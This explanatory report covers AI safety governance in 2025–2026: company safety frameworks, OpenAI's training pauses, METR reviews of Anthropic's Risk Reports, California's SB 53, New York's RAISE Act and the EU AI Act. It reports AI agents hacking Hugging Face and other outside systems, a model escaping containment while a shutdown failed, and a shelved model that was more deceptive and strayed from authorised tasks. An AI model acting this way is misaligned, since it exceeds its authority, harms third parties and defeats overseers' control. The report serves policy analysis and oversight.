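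OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in the same revision the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the clause, if a rival releases a model with a High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

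OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three, and the duty to announce a change would at least give critics something to respond to. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. A company that promises to stay more protective than a careless rival also lets that rival set its minimum standard, so one lax release could lower the requirements at several companies at once.

Anthropic's 2026 policy moved the subject to an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". In February 2026, TIME reported that the company now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This condition is much narrower than the old one. A company in second place would never have to delay, and in a close race each of the leading companies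 could sincerely believe that another was ahead.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back models or training at least four times, although its framework left it considerable discretion.

The first case was small. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that it had trained to work on long tasks. In use, the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests, the second step of any framework, had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests, as it explained in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

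The August pause was larger. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July and to OpenAI's determination on August 7, based on early evidence, that a model called Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company denied reacting directly to the Hugging Face incident, which is difficult to reconcile with its own post. The incident and the framework both contributed, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

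When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work involving Astra. New monitoring systems also used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored. Outside pressure may have contributed to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes several recent departures of senior safety staff and quotes Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also expected to offer shares to the public.

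Four days earlier Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page Risk Report. Anthropic, the company best known for promising to pause, therefore continued while its main rival, OpenAI, paused. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued on X that what matters is whether laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not the length of any fixed delay. The pause also bears on Anthropic's argument that acting alone is pointless, because OpenAI slowed down by itself for two weeks and remained one of the leading companies. This doesn't show that any company could keep its position through a pause of many months.

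An incident clearly prompted the third case. On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The company suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the model and planned a new one.

The incident tested the procedures that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The company had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not confirm a false alarm within another 30. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, past the deadline,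 before somebody stopped it by hand. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it could now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that it trains frontier models without live internet access.

In the fourth case, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' September 2026 report "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Internal tests prompted the decision, as they are meant to under a safety framework, but Jain cited the company's alignment standards rather than one of its published capability thresholds. Outside pressure may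 also have contributed, since a serious incident and a Senate investigation came in the same month. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety, but weaker evidence that safety frameworks lead it to do so. OpenAI did not connect a pause to one of its published thresholds until August, and even then it said that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based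 argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration.

### Who checks the company's judgment

Anthropic's new policy relies on Risk Reports instead of a fixed trigger, so much depends on whether the reports are accurate. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

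In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one, which is worrying because the low estimate depends mainly on the models' capabilities, and those are certain to change.

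Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second project, which METR published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. Anthropic had reworded that threshold in April, saying that it was clarifying the text without significantly changing the substance. The dispute is about the second step of the framework,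 deciding whether a model has reached the threshold, and the later steps depend on that decision.

The extra access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

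In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In response, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The bank comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI companies' staff and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. But the criticism of its independence is less convincing after the autumn reviews, in which it published several findings unfavourable to Anthropic.

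Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewer. The managers whose work is under review therefore no longer make these decisions alone, although the reviewer still can't order them to do anything.

For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on eight AI developers, using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of eight experts then gave each company an American-style letter grade. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D-.

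The graders used public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that publishes more tends to do better, as in the scoring of the White House commitments. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. Its ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the letter grades, because the panel applied the same standards to everyone. The grades came out before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and before OpenAI's pauses. In the area of "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people, no company scored above a D.

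## State laws in California and New York

Safety frameworks were voluntary in the United States until January 1, 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it or face fines. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 1, 2027. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

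### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training a model, and follow it
- keep the ability to shut the model down
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack
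- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

The bill's duty to hold back a dangerous model went well beyond the White House commitments of the year before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the shutdown duty covered only models that a company directly controlled, so it left out copies that other people had downloaded.

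The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener amended it on the industry's advice, dropping the penalty for perjury and a proposed state regulator. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the law instead. Bustamante records the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued that legislators usually wait for a technology to do harm and then lament it. Most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats opposed the bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's place as the industry's hub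 (CalChamber).

AI developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. OpenAI's opposition was awkward because its leaders had asked for an international authority 15 months earlier, though a company can consistently support federal rules and oppose state ones. Google also opposed the bill, as did Meta, which had a particular reason to because it published its models' weights and could not control what others did with them. Anthropic first asked for amendments and, after Wiener made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it.

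Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in the matter. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic uses, regardless of whether the model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

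The objection about size looks weak in hindsight, because the law that Newsom signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He probably accepted the later law because it requires much less of companies, so a misplaced threshold would do less harm. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the veto forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI.

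Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based his second bill on the report, and Anthropic supported that bill outright.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) openly draws on what the major developers were already doing. Its findings note that they had made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

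A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 2027 the state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

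The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law does not cover job losses, bias or ordinary fraud.

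A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. They include:

- how it sets capability thresholds and tests for them
- what safeguards it then applies
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use

It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

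Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part in them. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

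Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term is defined narrowly and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. An AI system could therefore break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, without clearly triggering the duty to report.

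The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not forbid them to report, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The rules do not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so they would have done little for an employee in a dispute over dealings with METR, which Tomek Korbak says was the issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

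Only the attorney general can seek fines, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and far less for the leaders. A California Legislature analysis shows that the maximum was $10 million until shortly before the final vote. The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and made the assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires a developer only to describe how it approaches outside assessment.

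### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than the final law, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten text on March 27, 2026. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

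Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as close to SB 53 in many respects. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The original RAISE Act defined large developers by their spending on computing, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the final version uses revenue, with the same $500 million cutoff as SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and report on new models.

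The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. Developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York is also creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the state attorney general can enforce some duties, according to Davis Polk. California gave the work to an emergency agency and the attorney general, both of which have many other duties. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower rules of its own.

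### From promise to duty

Nearly every duty in SB 53 has a voluntary ancestor.

| Duty in SB 53 | Voluntary promise it resembles | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Seoul commitments, 2024 | A fine for departing from it |
| Publish a report with each new model | White House commitments, sixth promise | A deadline, and set contents |
| Describe the use of outside assessors | White House commitments, first promise (red-teaming) | Disclosure only, with no duty to hire any |
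| Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | White House commitments, third promise | Public disclosure of the approach |
| Report critical incidents | White House commitments, second promise (sharing information about dangers) | A named recipient and a 15-day limit |
| Justify material changes to the framework | OpenAI's promise to announce safeguards it lowers because of a rival | A justification for every material change |
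| Protect employees who report dangers | None in the White House or Seoul texts | A right to sue, with legal costs for those who win |

SB 53 leaves out one promise, which companies made in Seoul, to give up a model whose risks they cannot reduce. The law requires a developer to stop only where the developer has promised to do so in its own framework.

This approach spared legislators from deciding which test for biological weapons is right, and it lets a company improve its methods without waiting for a new statute. It also answers the main complaint about the White House commitments, that breaking them had no consequences. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

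However, a company that promises more can be fined for more. Suppose Alder Labs, the fictional developer from the opening section, writes that it will consult outside experts "where appropriate". This covers the subject of outside assessment, but it would be hard to show that Alder had broken the promise. A rival that makes the more careful promise of an outside review for every model takes on more legal risk.

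SB 53 does little to prevent this. A framework must address all ten subjects, including capability thresholds, so a company could no longer leave thresholds out, as METR found that Cohere and Nvidia had done. But the law doesn't specify how low a threshold must be or how strong a safeguard must be. The remaining pressure comes from publication, which lets critics, customers and employees compare companies' frameworks. A court hearing a negligence case might also compare them. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would address the gap by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

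SB 53 also does not stop a company from weakening its framework. Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, the commitment to pause, in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect. The law requires only that a company publish a material change with its reasons, and Anthropic did so at once. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, so California may not have been able to enforce the policy that contained the promise.

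### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 has become public in the law's first eleven months. The clearest allegation of a violation came from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's missing web page. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If that is right, it is the kind of breach the law was written for, in which a company departs from its published commitments and the public can check. Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a case over it.

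Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first annual summary until after January 1, 2027, as ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* explains.

The Hugging Face breach led to the first serious legal action, which relied mainly on other laws. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the argument, which rests on California's computer crime law. That law forbids knowingly accessing a system without permission, or causing such access. A California statute in force since January 2026 also bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused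 the harm", which rules out the defence that OpenAI's agents did the hacking by themselves. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a court may ask why a group other than Hugging Face is bringing the claim.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on November 16.

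The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General) makes two main claims: that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted documents.

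The complaint's title page cites the nuisance and unfair competition statutes but not SB 53. Bonta's office has not publicly explained the omission. One possible reason is that the breach may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical incident. The agents were also running on unreleased models, for which the law requires the least public disclosure. The older laws are broader. A nuisance claim concerns the dangerous conduct itself, and a judge who upheld it could order OpenAI to change how it contains its models. SB 53 allows no such order because it lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. The unfair competition claim treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as statements that can deceive consumers, much as the FTC could under federal law.

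Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. It would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but a misleading statement to a large audience can count as many violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the suit singles it out for something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other labs' failures would not excuse OpenAI's under either claim, but they make it more important whether Bonta applies the same theory to those labs.

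### Preemption and the patchwork argument

A valid federal law can override a state law, which is called preemption. Congress has come close to preempting state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order instead. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money.

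An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The government has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal move since the order, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The court case that has gone furthest concerns Colorado, not California or New York (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

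The most detailed attempt in Congress to override state AI laws is a draft bill that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on June 4, 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording would probably suspend the central parts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, large developers would take on federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

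Supporters of federal preemption argue that developers release the same model nationwide, while each state could define a frontier model differently and require different reports on different schedules. In their view, the strictest state would in effect set national policy without a vote by the rest of the country, and legal costs would burden small companies most.

States answer that Congress has offered nothing to replace their laws. Newsom made this point even when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. The two frontier laws are also too similar to be good examples of a patchwork. New York dropped much of its own text to match California's, both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the main duties, and a developer could write one framework to satisfy both. New York's new office may also accept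 compliance with federal rules in place of its own incident reports. The patchwork argument is stronger against the many state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, because they differ much more.

California's legislators evidently saw some merit in uniform rules, since SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk. California's and New York's laws also converged on the weaker standard, after the industry had lobbied against the stronger one. Developers that wanted uniform rules therefore got most of that uniformity without Congress acting.

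## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union has one AI law for all 27 member countries, so developers there have less reason to complain of a patchwork of laws. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Lawmakers originally meant it to cover only uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, they added duties for the underlying models, as Bertuzzi explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them, and most leading Western developers have signed it.

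### What the Act requires of developers

The lighter duties apply to every "general-purpose" model, one that can do many tasks. As a working test, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats models as general-purpose if they can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

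Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities are too limited. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. It considers factors such as how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's guide to this part of the Act.

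The Act's threshold is a tenth of California's. It is also less rigid, because the Commission can designate models below it and exempt models above it. The power to designate smaller models largely addresses Governor Newsom's complaint about size thresholds in SB 1047, provided that the Commission notices dangerous ones in time.

### The duties applied to one model

Few developers still publish how much computation they used to train a model, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Its paper on the Llama 3 models reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders can check this figure with a common rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per model weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of these are for making a prediction and four are for learning from the error. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.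 Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25.

The model is therefore above the European threshold but below California's, so SB 53 does not cover it. The table combines the general duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* with the extra duties for systemic risk, taken from the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

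| Duty | What it would mean for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Meta keeps technical records and gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities |
| Copyright | Meta adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Training data | Meta publishes a summary of the training content |
| Notification | Meta tells the Commission that the model has passed the threshold |
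| Evaluation | Meta tests the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Risk assessment | Meta assesses and reduces systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model |
| Incident reporting | Meta tracks serious incidents and reports them "without undue delay" |
| Security | Meta protects the model and the physical equipment behind it |

The last two duties fit this model badly. Meta published the weights, so protecting them from theft achieves little, and Meta cannot see what people do with the copies they download. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation requirements, but not if they carry systemic risk.

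Meta does not have to do any of this immediately, because although the duties began on August 2, 2025, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. By then Meta could reasonably argue that a three-year-old model is no longer among the most capable. A model first released in September 2025 had no grace period.

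### How the code works

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks but mostly doesn't specify how. The code of practice gives more detail, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of models with systemic risk.

The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, about two months late. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and member states, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission appointed independent experts, rather than the companies, to write the text. Nine of them are named on the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), including Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2015 open letter and supported SB 1047, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European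 Parliament. Industry has a weaker role in this form of co-regulation than in British broadcast advertising, where an industry committee writes the code.

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, and much of it resembles the companies' own safety frameworks. A signatory writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. For each model, it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests for these risks, normally with help from independent outside evaluators, and compares the results with criteria it set beforehand. If the risks are unacceptable, it may not continue developing the model or release it until it has reduced them. It explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model.

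The safety chapter includes the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. California left that promise out of SB 53. Each signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to an official body, which California's law does not require.

The code also sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026, which SB 53's narrower reporting duty may not cover.

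Signatories also commit to assigning responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team had no such outside rule to appeal to. However, the code requires only "appropriate" resources, which is looser than the fixed share of computing power that OpenAI had promised the team.

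### What signing gains

A signatory can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account a company's commitments under the code.

Signing the code of practice gives a company less protection than British employers get from following an approved workplace-safety code. Under the AI Act, only following a formal European technical standard creates a presumption of compliance. Until such a standard exists, the code is meant to help companies demonstrate compliance, but the Commission could still find that a signatory had followed it poorly or that its risk assessment was inadequate.

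A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. It must demonstrate what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which it has to design without knowing whether the European Commission will judge them adequate. The company can still sign later, since the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Meta did not sign any part of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

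The companies gave their reasons in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed the whole code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Anthropic was more enthusiastic and said the code reflected principles it had long supported.

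Copyright apparently bothered some of these companies more than safety did. That makes sense, because the leading developers already had safety frameworks they could adapt, whereas the copyright chapter affected the data they use to train every model. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is harder to assess. The code is vague in places, but a company that rejects it has even less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

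### The Commission's powers and the largest possible fine

Nobody could enforce the duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Quartz (2026).

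The Commission's right to evaluate a model is a significant change. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the site that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". California's attorney general has complained about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas. Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine a company for misleading answers, whatever its investigation found.

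The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, or about 6,000 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine close to the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google $1 billion, roughly 0.25% of parent company Alphabet's 2025 revenue, under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. A similar percentage of Meta's revenue would be about $500 million. Losing access to the European market would probably threaten a company of that size more than the fine would.

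### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had any of these powers. On July 31, Reuters reported that officials were discussing incidents in which the companies' AI agents had entered outside systems during tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI had also notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which also covers the first use of the new powers.

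The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of released models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

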